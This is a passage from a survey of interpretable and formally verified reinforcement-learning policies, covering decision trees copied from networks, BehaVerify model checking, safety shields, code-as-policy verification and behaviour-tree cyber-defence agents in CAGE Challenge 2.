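A common fault in the field, according to Kohler and colleagues, is claiming that policies are readable without testing the claim, though they do not count the papers that do this. *DiPRL*, whose shortest program balances a pole with a single weighted sum, leaves evaluation by people to future work.

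The same three researchers make a stronger claim elsewhere. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, call their programs for scheduling factory jobs "human-understandable". The experiments they list among their contributions concern the quality of the schedules and the computing budget. They print the following program, reproduced here with the quantities spelled out:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*load_balance - 0.84*available_machines
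        + 1.20*available_operations - 0.84*job_time_balance
        - 1.84*shortest_operation_balance > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*load_balance + 1.66*available_machines
        + 1.35*available_operations - 1.98*job_time_balance
        + 1.46*shortest_operation_balance > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest processing time
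```

The inputs have names and factories already use all three scheduling rules, so a manager could understand each possible action immediately. The conditions are harder to understand. If all five quantities equal 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program favours the job with the most work remaining. If the last quantity rises to 0.7, the first sum falls to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining. The manager can check this arithmetic but would struggle to explain why a change of 0.2 should reverse the priority. Only a test with managers could show whether they can predict such switches.

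### What reading can reveal

The best evidence for readable policies comes from a fault that went unnoticed for years. Neural networks had played *Pong* well for about a decade when Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues read the rules that one of their object-based SCoBots used to choose its actions (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). They found that it relied on the position of the opponent's paddle.

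Kohler and colleagues repaired this same fault in their 2024 program by changing one variable. The score against the standard opponent does not reveal it. A behavioural test can, but someone must first think of that test, and reading the policy suggested which one to try.

This discovery depended on meaningful inputs and on a reader who knew that a good player should watch the ball. A program that tested "feature 13" would not have looked suspicious, even if feature 13 tracked the opponent. A network defender might have a similar flaw, such as a rule that identifies bots by the time of day because all the simulated attacks took place at night. A security engineer would notice the problem, but a programmer with no experience of attacks might not.

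Some faults are visible to anyone who reads the program. In *ReShap*, one neural network that played *Ms. Pac-Man* was converted into a decision tree with a single leaf, which chooses action 8 in every state. The network had chosen that action in all 173,506 recorded steps. A person can simulate this tree perfectly and easily see that the agent does not react to the game.

Reading a tree may reveal less about the network it copies. On the spacecraft task, one of Qian and colleagues' trees agreed with its network in only 78.0% of states. When the tree controlled the spacecraft, it earned only 45.6% of the network's return. A programmatic agent avoids this problem only if the program that people read is also the one that runs. The trees printed in *ReShap* do not meet this condition, because Qian and colleagues cut them to three levels to make them legible but measured performance with the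 full trees.

### Long programs and hidden parts

Ringer and Tokic (2026) note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves, but on two tasks with simulated walking or running robots, even trees of this size earned only 46% and 56% of the reward of the networks they copied. Their trees for mountain car grew to as many as 340 leaves, while Kohler and colleagues' policy handles the same task with three formulas.

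Ringer and Tokic shorten a tree by counting how often the agent visits each branch and removing the branches it uses least. They then run the agent again and undo the cut if the average reward has fallen too far. For the pole-balancing task, this reduced a tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. The results for a version of the spacecraft task were less favourable:

| Leaves | Share of the network's reward |
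|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 713 | 83% |
| 116 | 52% |
| 32 | 78% |

The tree with 32 leaves is much easier to read than the original, but it earns about an eighth less reward. The tree with 116 leaves is longer and earns even less, so performance does not improve consistently with length. Rewards also varied widely between episodes, so small differences are unreliable.

This method of shortening is risky in safety-critical work because the most important branches may be ones the agent rarely uses. A network defender might have a branch for an attack that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. If the test episodes do not include that attack, removing the branch does not lower the reward. The shorter program is easier to read but can no longer handle the attack. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely visited branches are crucial, but their reward check protects such a branch only if removing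 it lowers the reward in the test episodes. A proof can cover cases that readers and test episodes miss.

Ringer and Tokic also did no user study, and they question whether the number of leaves is an adequate measure. A larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure inputs. For the same reason, a limit on program length can make programs harder to understand if developers meet it by combining several simple tests into one weighted sum.

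People also cannot read the parts of a program that a neural network computes. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* tree, the network comes before the first test, so every branch depends on its output. In Lyu and colleagues' system, a neural network produces the movements, and in Hu and colleagues' network defender, a neural network chooses the program.

Even a short program with no hidden parts can have effects that are hard to foresee. Someone may correctly predict each action of the mountain-car policy without knowing how many times the car will cross the valley before it reaches the top. Foreseeing effects is harder with many agents, because a swarm can behave in ways that are not apparent from any single robot's program.

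### Names, comments and explanations

The names that make a program readable can also mislead. A computer ignores comments and does not check whether a routine's name describes what it does. The following invented routine for a network defender runs correctly, but its comment is false:

```
def defend(senders):
    # Block confirmed bots only
    for sender in senders:
        if sender.packets_per_second > 500:
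            block(sender)
```

The code blocks every sender above the limit, including a customer uploading a video. An engineer in a hurry may read only the name and the comment. Someone who traced the code would predict correctly what it does, so the program could score well on a test of simulatability that doesn't reflect how people actually read it.

Automatic programming is another source of such errors. In Bosio and colleagues' method, a language model writes a program, and an optimiser then changes its numbers. If the model's comment called a threshold "a small safety margin", the optimiser could make the margin large or negative without changing the comment. Developers can remove comments before a review or generate new ones after tuning, but a reviewer must still compare the new comments with the code.

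Written explanations can have the same weakness. Qian and colleagues used a language model to describe the decisions of their trees. The explanation for one *Ms. Pac-Man* state restates that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs, then describes the state as a "high-certainty scenario" for action 7. The certainty comes from the training data, where the network chose action 7 in 75,899 of the 76,141 examples at that leaf (99.7%). This figure measures how consistently the network acted, not whether action 7 was a good move, but an operator could easily take it as a reason to trust the decision.

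People's reports of their own understanding do not resolve this problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a study in which 128 people saw AI-written explanations of visualisations meant to explain AI models. In their written answers, 80 people (62.5%) reported better understanding, more trust or both, and 21 (16.4%) reported doubt, lower trust or no change in trust. Participants were answering a question about their perceived understanding and perceived trust, and a fluent but wrong explanation might have raised both.

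Trust is useful only when it is higher for good policies than for bad ones. Qian and colleagues call one of their tasks "trust calibration" and describe showing people paired clips of the original network and the tree. But the measure they define is a single rating of the tree, which cannot show whether participants would trust a faulty tree less. In a stronger study, researchers would give some readers a program with a known fault, such as the *Pong* policy that relies on the opponent's paddle, and give others a corrected version. They could then count how many readers find the fault and check whether those who miss it trust the program as much as readers of the corrected version do.

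## Proving that the programs behave safely

To prove that an agent behaves safely, engineers need a model of the program, a model of the environment and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must always or eventually do. The result holds only for those models and that specification, so a mistake in any of them can leave the real agent unsafe even if the proof is correct.

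The standard model is a transition system, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of states, including some starting states, and a list of the transitions that each action allows. Labels record which simple facts, such as "the battery is low", are true in each state. If the environment can respond to an action in several ways, the model has a transition for each response. Every possible history of the system is a path from state to state, and the specification determines which paths are acceptable.

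### Invariants

Many safety requirements say only that the system must never enter an unsafe state. Since the system may run forever, nobody can follow every path to its end. The usual solution is an inductive invariant, which Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, define as a set of states that meets three conditions:

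1. It contains every starting state.
2. From any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.
3. It contains no unsafe state.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, and its brakes reduce its speed by at least 2 metres per second every second. It must not reach the wall while still moving. The set of all states in which the robot is short of the wall fails the second condition, because a robot 10 centimetres away at 6 metres per second will hit the wall whatever it does. A better set takes speed into account. If *d* is the distance to the wall in metres and *v* is the speed, it contains the states where

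$$d\ge\frac{v^{2}}{4}$$

The right-hand side is the longest distance the robot could need to stop, which is 9 metres at a speed of 6 metres per second. If the robot starts in this set and its program always brakes, the set is an inductive invariant, because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the wall.

Software can often find such sets. Anderson and colleagues use a verifier that starts with a range for each quantity, such as a distance of 19 to 20 metres and a speed of 5 to 6 metres per second. It then computes ranges that are certain to contain every state the robot could reach one step later, and repeats this. The ranges may also include states that the robot can never reach, so the verifier sometimes fails to prove that a safe program is safe. It does not approve an unsafe program unless the model or the specification is wrong.

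### Statements about time

A program must be shown to complete its task as well as avoid unsafe states, since a drone could avoid crashing by never taking off. Temporal logic can express both what must never happen and what must eventually happen. The examples in this table are invented.

| Operator | Meaning | Example for a network defender |
|---|---|---|
| Next (○) | True at the next step | If Defend fails, Alert runs at the next step |
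| Eventually (◇) | True now or at some later step | The servers respond again |
| Always (□) | True now and at every later step | Defend does not block the backup server |
| Until (U) | One statement stays true until another becomes true | Traffic stays limited until the flood ends |

Engineers can combine the operators. For example, □(attack confirmed ⇒ ◇ Defend runs) requires that every confirmed attack eventually leads to Defend.

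These operators belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what happens along a single path. Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic, so it can also state that a suitable path exists. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drone on a 20×20 grid. At each tick, the drone moves north, south, east or west, and the model does not specify which.

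| Specification | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AF (drone at goal) | The drone eventually reaches the goal on every path | False |
| AG EF (drone at goal) | From every state the drone can get into, some path leads to the goal | True |

The first specification is false because the drone could alternate between north and south forever. If it picked each direction with equal probability, it would eventually reach the goal with probability 1. But the model includes only which moves are possible, not how likely they are, so a single infinite path that never reaches the goal refutes the specification.

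A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, can decide both questions by working backwards from the goal. For the second specification, it starts with a set containing only the goal and repeatedly adds every state from which at least one move leads into the set. After at most 38 rounds, the set covers the whole grid. For the first specification, it adds a state only if every move leads into the set. Only one of the four moves from a cell next to the goal reaches it, so the set never grows.

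### Checking a behaviour tree

BehaVerify, a tool from Vanderbilt University, applies this method to behaviour trees. It works as follows:

1. The engineer writes a file that contains the tree, the rules by which the environment changes, and the specifications. Each variable is true or false, an item from a list, or a whole number within fixed limits.
2. BehaVerify translates the tree and the environment into a finite set of states and transitions.
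3. A model checker called nuXmv tests each specification.
4. If a specification is false, nuXmv returns a counterexample, which is a path that violates it. BehaVerify can draw this path as one picture of the tree per tick.

The second step largely determines the speed. A naive translation follows the tick from node to node and makes each visit a separate transition, so the drone's first two ticks take 15 transitions. BehaVerify instead combines the effects of a whole tick into one transition. If one leaf adds 1 to a variable *x* and a later leaf reads it, the translation gives the later leaf *x* + 1 and doesn't need to store an intermediate state. This loses nothing, because the tool defines a behaviour tree's states as the states between ticks. Specifications can still refer to values in the middle of a tick.

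Serbinowska and colleagues compared the two translations on trees of increasing size, with a limit of five minutes per check. Times are in seconds.

| Nodes in the tree | CTL, one transition per tick | CTL, naive | LTL, one transition per tick | LTL, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | Timed out |
| 519 | 0.24 | Timed out | 13.62 | Timed out |
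| 2,055 | 2.24 | Timed out | 153.65 | Timed out |

The tool checked the branching-time property of the 2,055-node tree in 2.24 seconds, while the naive translation timed out on trees with 519 or more nodes. The 2,055-node tree is the largest, but it has only 8,200 possible states because its variables can take few values. A drone controller with just over 30 nodes took 87 seconds because the drone's position, height and other variables gave it about 7 million reachable states. The number of nodes is therefore a poor guide to how hard a tree is to verify.

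If a model has too many states, engineers can settle for weaker evidence. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification, which searches for a counterexample but can't prove that none exists, and run-time monitoring, which checks the specification while the agent operates.

### A low battery that hid a critical one

That drone controller is a close recreation of a tree from Ingrand (2025), in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*. The drone surveys an area, flies to a charging station if its battery is low, and lands if its battery is critical. In simplified form, the tree is:

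```
Reactive sequence (starts again from the left at every tick)
  1. Sequence (resumes at the child that was running)
       1a. Measure the battery. If it is critical, land.
       1b. If it is low, fly to the charging station.
  2. Check the drone's position estimate. If it has failed, land.
  3. Take off and survey the area.
```

The tree looks sensible, because the battery check comes first and the outer sequence restarts at every tick. The inner sequence, however, has a memory. If one of its children returns Running, the next tick goes straight to that child. This can produce the following failure:

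| Tick | Battery | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Measures the battery and sets off for the charging station |
| 2 | Critical | Continues to the charging station without measuring the battery |

At the second tick the drone should land, but step 1a receives no tick because the low-battery case masks the critical one. Serbinowska and colleagues found this case with BehaVerify when they specified that the landing action must be active whenever the tree is active and the battery is critical.

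Ingrand had used his own tool to prove a similar-sounding property, that if the battery measurement has finished and the battery is critical, the drone will eventually try to land. He also proved that the attempt comes within two ticks. Both results are correct, but neither requires the drone to measure the battery again during the flight to the charger. According to Serbinowska and colleagues, the fault is in the tree, and Ingrand's tool could in principle find it too.

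A sequence without memory would return to the battery check at every tick. Memory can also make verification slower. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the controller to store this memory in ordinary variables instead of in the nodes, which reduced the reachable states from about 7 million to about 95,000. Checking that the drone stayed within its height limits then took 0.48 seconds instead of 87. Ingrand's tool did not finish this check within the five-minute limit. In his own paper, listing all 49 million states of his model took about 76 minutes.

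### A neural network inside the tree

BehaVerify can also check a tree with a neural network in one of its leaves. Serbinowska and colleagues put a drone on a 10×10 grid with 22 obstacles and trained two networks to replace its route planner. The input is four whole numbers that give the positions of the drone and its goal, and the output is one of four directions or no move.

Each input number has ten possible values, so there are only 10,000 combinations. BehaVerify ran each network on all of them and stored the outputs in a table. The model checker then used the table instead of analysing the network's 1,000 neurons. The results are exact for these two networks.

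| | Network with 100% accuracy | Network with 99.95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never enters an obstacle | Proved in 0.87 seconds | Proved in 0.95 seconds |
| Always reaches its goal, unless the goal is inside an obstacle | Proved in 9.24 seconds | False |

The accuracies are for the training data. If 99.95% held for the whole table, five of the 10,000 entries would be wrong. In the counterexample, the second network chose an action that left the drone where it was, so the network received the same input at the next tick and chose the same action again. The drone could therefore get stuck forever short of its goal, although it never hit anything.

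Accuracy counts all errors equally, whereas the model checker followed an error's consequences from tick to tick. This approach works only when the inputs have few possible values. The table would need 810,000 rows for a 30×30 grid and 100 million for a 100×100 grid. BehaVerify has other ways to represent networks with larger or continuous inputs, but Serbinowska and colleagues did not test them in this paper.

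### Trees copied from neural networks

Another approach is to replace the network with a program before attempting a proof. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with VIPER, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. Like the racing-program search of the same year, VIPER queries the network for its action in the states that the imitating tree reaches.

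VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly. The weight is the difference between the best and worst returns the agent could expect from its next action:

$$w(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_{a}Q^{*}(s,a)$$

Here *V*\* is the expected return if the agent follows the network, and *Q*\* is the expected return if it takes action *a* and then follows the network. Suppose these values are 10 and 0 when the ball in *Pong* is about to pass the paddle, and 10 and 9.5 when the ball is far away. The first state then appears 20 times as often in the data used to build the tree. In *Pong*, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for a similar method without these weights.

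Bastani and colleagues could not prove that this tree always wins because they had no model of the game's physics. So they wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces around a box and the player loses if the ball gets past a paddle at the bottom. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played this version perfectly in simulation.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the box always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the physics both consist of linear formulas that apply in different regions, so the claim can be written as a large combination of linear inequalities. They gave the negation of this claim to Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of formulas. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the claim is true.

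Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the box, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in two alternative ways, by adding a rule for those states at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 proved that the player never loses after either change, and each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would fail on others.

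A tree that a solver can check quickly may still be hard to read. Kohler and colleagues object that VIPER can produce trees too large for anyone to work through by hand.

### Checking neural networks directly

Bastani and colleagues also compared their tree with a neural network in the full game of *Pong*. For five game states, they measured how far the inputs could change before the chosen action might change. This took less than 2.9 seconds per state for the tree. For the network, a verifier called Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

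These times are a poor guide to the gap today. Reluplex was a leading tool in 2018, but researchers now compare newer verifiers every year on standard networks and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest, which measures speed and the ability to handle large problems. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many tools still support only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, although work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, has begun.

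Many of these tools also check less than a safety engineer needs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification. An open-loop check covers a network's outputs for a range of inputs, for example whether a classifier still recognises a slightly altered image. A closed-loop check covers what happens when the network controls a system over time, such as a car that must keep a safe distance. The competition tests open-loop verification, but at least one entrant, CORA, can do both.

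For the drone with the faulty network, an open-loop check could establish that the network never chooses "no move" away from the goal, but it would not rule out the drone circling forever between several cells.

A closed-loop proof needs a model of the environment whether the controller is a program or a neural network. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and correct, useful environment models among the current challenges for verifying reinforcement learning. Programs with few branches and simple arithmetic are easier to analyse than large networks. But the size of the state space also matters. BehaVerify's exact result for a network with 1,000 neurons depended on the small number of possible inputs, and a program with a very large state space can be impractical to verify.

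### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield makes it possible to use a neural network without verifying it. The designer verifies a simple fallback program and lets the network act only when its action cannot lead out of the safe set. Anderson and colleagues write the combined policy as:

```
if every possible next state after the network's action is in the safe set:
    take the network's action
else:
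    take the verified program's action
```

The safe set is an inductive invariant for the fallback program. Suppose the robot in the earlier example is 10 metres from the wall and a network keeps its speed at 6 metres per second, at which it needs 9 metres to stop. After a tenth of a second the robot will be 9.4 metres away, so the shield allows the action. Another tenth of a second at that speed would bring it to 8.8 metres, so the shield brakes instead. The robot stops in time however badly the network drives, as long as the brakes work as the model assumes.

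Anderson and colleagues tested this approach during training, when an agent is most likely to try something dangerous. Without a shield, agents trained with either of two standard learning methods, one of them designed for safety, broke the safety rules in 8 of 10 simulated tasks. In the pendulum-balancing task, agents trained with the method designed for safety broke the rules an average of 9,906 times per training run.

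An overcautious fallback program can block good actions, so Anderson and colleagues improve it during training. Their method, REVEL, builds on PROPEL, which alternates between training a network and finding a program that imitates it. REVEL accepts only programs that the verifier can prove safe. REVEL clearly outperformed a fixed shield on four of the ten tasks. In simulated cruise control, for example, it closed the gap to the car in front faster without crashing.

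These proofs took a lot of computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time finding new shields. On one of these tasks, it spent about seven hours on the shields and 16 minutes on the network. Verifying the networks directly would have been harder still, as the best tools of 2020 failed to verify any of them within half an hour.

A shield that waits until the last moment can also make an agent perform badly. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields of this type intervene only when the agent is about to act unsafely, and then force an action that may be far from the best one. In the example above, the robot would approach at full speed and then brake as hard as it could, when a better policy might have slowed down earlier.

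More recent work reduces what the designer must know in advance, but it weakens the guarantee. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model, learned from data, that includes the remaining uncertainty about how the environment behaves. It blocks any policy that could be unsafe under some behaviour consistent with the data. This guarantees safety with high confidence but not certainty. In *RECREG* (2026), the agent learns both the fallback policy and an estimate of the safe set. Early in training, what it has learned may be wrong, so the shield can let unsafe actions through.

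### When a language model writes the specification

Language models can easily write programs for many tasks, but each task also needs its own specification. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write both. Their system, NeSyRo, gives the model an instruction, such as putting a tomato in a drawer, along with the robot's observations and a list of its skills. The model writes a specification and then a program, which it revises until Z3 confirms that the program satisfies the specification.

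This check cannot show whether the specification is right. If the language model wrongly assumes that the drawer is unlocked, both the specification and the program can contain that mistake, and the program can still pass. NeSyRo therefore also checks each step against the robot's observations. A planner tests whether the step's preconditions are met, and a second language model estimates how plausible the step is. If the combined score is too low, the system writes a short program to gather information, for example by testing whether the drawer is locked, and then revises the step.

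The table compares three systems in simulation. The first writes code without a solver, the second adds a solver check, and the third is NeSyRo. Each number is the average success rate over four task types.

| Information available at the start | Code only | Code and solver check | NeSyRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 73% | 79% | 86% |
| Most of it | 31% | 36% | 68% |
| Less than half | 18% | 23% | 61% |

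The solver check added about 5 percentage points in each row. The full system helped much more when information was missing. In real robot arm trials under these conditions, NeSyRo succeeded 57.5% of the time, compared with 10.6% for code alone, and irreversible actions fell from 53 to 7. These experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated language model. With the stronger o3, success on long simulated tasks still rose from 45% to 75%.

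Some failures came from the robot's movements rather than the code. In tasks that required turning on a light, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time even when it had all the information, mainly because it could not press the switch accurately enough. A solver that assumes "press the switch" always works cannot detect this problem.

### Differences between the model and the real system

Even a correct proof does not ensure safety if the model of the environment is wrong. On an icy floor, for example, the robot's brakes might reduce its speed by only 1 metre per second every second. The shield would still start braking 9.4 metres from the wall, but the robot would hit the wall at about 4 metres per second. Anderson and colleagues assume a fixed worst-case model and warn that inexperienced users may trust a guarantee based on a poor description of the environment. Describing the worst case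 is even harder for a network defender, because the environment includes an attacker who looks for actions that the designers did not foresee.

Simplifications can also limit what a proof covers. All the systems in the BehaVerify paper are finite, so a drone jumps from one grid cell to the next, and the proof does not cover what a real drone might hit between cells. Bastani and colleagues kept continuous values when they proved that a tree could balance a pole on a cart, but they replaced the physics with a linear approximation and covered only the first ten time steps.

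A specification can also be too weak, as in Ingrand's battery property, or easy to satisfy in a useless way. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return to its charging station from time to time. If it has no other goal, it can satisfy this requirement by never leaving.

Finally, the deployed program may differ from the one in the proof. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) identifies at least three definitions of a parallel node in the literature, and different rules for when a node with memory should clear its saved position. The same tree can therefore behave differently in two software libraries. BehaVerify also assumes that every node responds instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. On a real drone, the battery level may change during a tick.

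BehaVerify reduces the risk of such differences by generating the robot's Python code from the same file that it verifies. It can also generate a Haskell version, so that developers can compare the two. Ingrand goes further and runs the verified model itself on the drone. He acknowledges that his translation tool may contain errors, and the proof still does not cover the code that flies the drone or reads its sensors.

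Both tools also verify a fixed tree. Ingrand notes that model checking is too slow for a tree that changes while it runs. For his drone, listing the reachable states of a changed tree could take more than an hour, and the flight would probably be over by then.

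## Programmatic agents in cyber defence

Network defenders already describe much of their work as named operations. OpenC2, a standard language for sending commands to security equipment, defines verbs such as "scan", "contain", "redirect" and "restore". A designer of symbolic actions can therefore start from an existing vocabulary, but must still decide what each verb does on a particular machine. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that four training simulators included only a small part of OpenC2's list. Hicks and colleagues point out that defenders usually work through command lines and graphical tools, which don't come with a fixed list of choices.

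Named actions also make it easier to set permissions. Stopping a service or wiping a user's computer interrupts the work the defender is meant to protect, and according to Lohn and colleagues, even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval. An organisation could let an agent scan machines and place decoys freely, but require a person's consent before it restores a server. That rule is much easier to write when "restore" is a single action than when the agent outputs raw router settings.

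The experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed also wanted a log of each decision and its reasons, so that people could later check whether a response was lawful and proportionate. An agent with named actions can record each decision, such as "restore enterprise server 1", but not the reason for it if a neural network made the choice.

### The network in CAGE Challenge 2

Most research on behaviour trees for network defence uses CAGE Challenge 2. Its simulated network supports a factory and has 13 machines in three subnets, or sections:

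| Subnet | Machines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| User | Five user hosts | Ordinary, non-critical work |
| Enterprise | Three servers and the defender's own host | Supporting the users |
| Operational | One operational server and three hosts | Running the critical service |

The attacker starts with full control of one user host, and the defender can't remove it from there. To reach the operational server, it has to find other machines, break into them and gain full control. Kiely and colleagues give the defender's reward at each step as:

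$$R=-0.1\,(h-1)-s-c-10\,d$$

Here *h* and *s* are the numbers of hosts and servers the attacker fully controls. The term *c* is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and *d* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The best possible total is zero.

Suppose the attacker fully controls three hosts and one server. The defender loses 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points per step. Restoring the server carries a one-point penalty, so it improves the defender's score if it keeps the attacker out for more than one step. Restoring a user host prevents a loss of only 0.1 points per step, so it must keep the attacker out for more than ten steps to improve the score, unless it also stops the attacker from moving to other machines.

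The penalty for restoring a machine represents the interruption to its users, but it is the same for an ordinary user's computer and for the operational server. Hicks and colleagues give a general warning about accidentally scoring different outcomes the same. The formula has no penalty for decoys, although on a real network someone would have to install and maintain them.

Both active attackers follow scripts. B-line, the direct attacker, knows the layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander, the exploratory attacker, has no map and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before it enters the next. A third opponent does nothing, which tests whether the defender overreacts. Almost all entrants scored zero against it, the best possible score.

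Entrants defended this network in different ways. The best defender against the exploratory attacker lost between 16 and 17 points in 100 steps. It relied heavily on analysing machines and removing the attacker before the attacker gained full control. Another entrant, a group of neural networks that voted on each action, used many more decoys. Placing a decoy takes the defender one step, while the attacker usually wastes at least two before it recognises the trap. This defender did better against the direct attacker, but lost between 19 and 20 points against the exploratory one.

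None of these results shows what a fully readable defender could do. The only entrant without a deep neural network searched through possible future moves. It scored lowest and was too slow to complete the evaluation.

### A behaviour tree around neural networks

The winning entry, from the team CardiffUni, was one of those with a separate neural defender for each attacker. It chose one defender after the opening moves and kept it for the rest of the episode. An attacker can exploit this by changing its strategy later. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built an agent that keeps checking for such changes, presented in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*. The agent came out of a research programme sponsored by the US National Security Agency. Vanderbilt University's *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-defense* describes the programme as an effort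 to combine symbolic models with neural components.

Potteiger and colleagues first looked for the structure of the behaviour tree in a much simpler game about a forest fire. The forest is a random network of ten trees, and fire spreads from one tree to its neighbours. The firefighter can't see the fire directly. At each step it can place a drone, switch a drone on to see the surrounding trees, or put fire retardant on a tree. These moves stand for placing a decoy, analysing a machine, and removing an attacker or restoring a machine.

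Genetic programming then designed the behaviour tree. This method starts with a population of programs, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Potteiger and colleagues began with 16 trees and a simple hand-written one, and ran the process for 200 generations. They scored each candidate *x* by:

$$F(x)=c_v\,|I|-c_l\,|x|-c_f\sum_{t}B_t$$

Here |*I*| is the number of forest trees the firefighter can see, |*x*| is the number of nodes in the behaviour tree, and *B<sub>t</sub>* is the number of fully burning forest trees at step *t*. The three constants set the importance of each term. The score therefore favours small behaviour trees that reveal the fire and contain it. In simplified form, the winning structure was:

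```
Sequence
  1. If the attacker's strategy has changed, select a new defence
  2. Choose a type of operation
  3. Carry out the chosen type:
       analyse a machine, place a decoy, or remove/restore
```

The tree found by the search scored −19.45, the same as a tree an expert had built by hand. The search started from nodes that people had designed, including one for selecting a strategy. It saved an expert from having to arrange about a dozen parts, but it did not discover a better way to defend a network.

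Potteiger and colleagues then built the learned parts for CAGE Challenge 2. They cut the 145 actions to the 52 they considered meaningful and trained one neural controller against each scripted attacker. A recurrent neural network, which can process a sequence of inputs, predicted which attacker was active from the last five observations. It learned from examples that the simulator had labelled with the correct attacker. A fixed rule chose the decoys.

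For the final test, the attacker began with the exploratory strategy and changed to the direct one at a random point between steps 10 and 30. These are average total rewards over 1,000 episodes:

| Defender | Reward |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni, which keeps its first choice of defence | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree with the learned detector | −19.56 |
| Behaviour tree that the simulator informs of the change | −17.84 |

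The tree with the learned detector reduced losses by 39%. It achieved almost 90% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the change would have brought. Against attackers that never changed strategy, the tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni's agent.

This comparison measures the value of changing defences during an episode, which CardiffUni's agent could not do with or without a tree. To find out what the tree itself adds, researchers would have to test an agent that has the same detector and two controllers but no tree. A few lines of ordinary code could probably connect these components just as well as the tree does.

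The tree's clearest contribution is its running record. Its software displays which nodes are active, so an operator can see when the agent changes its defence, places a decoy or moves from analysis to removal. An entry might show that the agent identified the direct attacker, selected the defence for it and then chose to restore a server. The operator still cannot see why the detector classified the attacker as it did or why the controller chose that server over another. Potteiger and colleagues did not test whether the display helped people understand the agent or catch its mistakes.

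Formal verification has the same limits here. A model checker could prove that the tree always selects a defence before it chooses an operation. Proving that the tree restores the right machine would require analysing the controllers, whose input is a list of 52 bits. BehaVerify used a look-up table for a drone with 10,000 possible inputs. A similar table here would need up to 2⁵² rows, or about 4.5 quadrillion, although only a small share of those inputs can occur.

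### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent with two defences may have no good option when it meets something neither was trained for. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) added a monitor to the tree to detect such cases. For each scripted attacker, they ran the agent for 10,000 episodes and recorded a million transitions, which took about 27 hours. Each transition consists of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation.

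During operation, the monitor checks how often the new observation has followed the previous observation and action in the records. It raises an alarm if this transition is absent or rarer than a chosen threshold. The table shows how many of 1,000 episodes set off at least one alarm, even though the agent faced attackers it had trained against.

| Threshold | Exploratory attacker | Direct attacker |
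|---|---|---|
| 0 (only transitions never recorded) | 15 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the threshold is a share of all recorded transitions, as the definition suggests, then a threshold of 1 in 100,000 covers any transition recorded fewer than ten times. Most episodes are long enough to contain at least one such transition. Samaddar and colleagues therefore set the threshold to zero, so the monitor checks only whether a transition has been recorded before.

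With this setting, the monitor detected an attacker's change of strategy at the next step. The tree then restored the affected machine and switched to the other defence one step later. These episodes had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without the restoration, the network kept moving into states that the agent had never encountered, even after the switch to the correct defence.

Samaddar and colleagues also removed everything the agent had learned about the direct attacker, so that the attacker would be new to it. The monitor still detected the change quickly, but unfamiliar transitions continued because the agent had no suitable defence to switch to. They intend such cases to be handed to human experts, but their experiment included no experts, so it does not show whether a person could take over in time.

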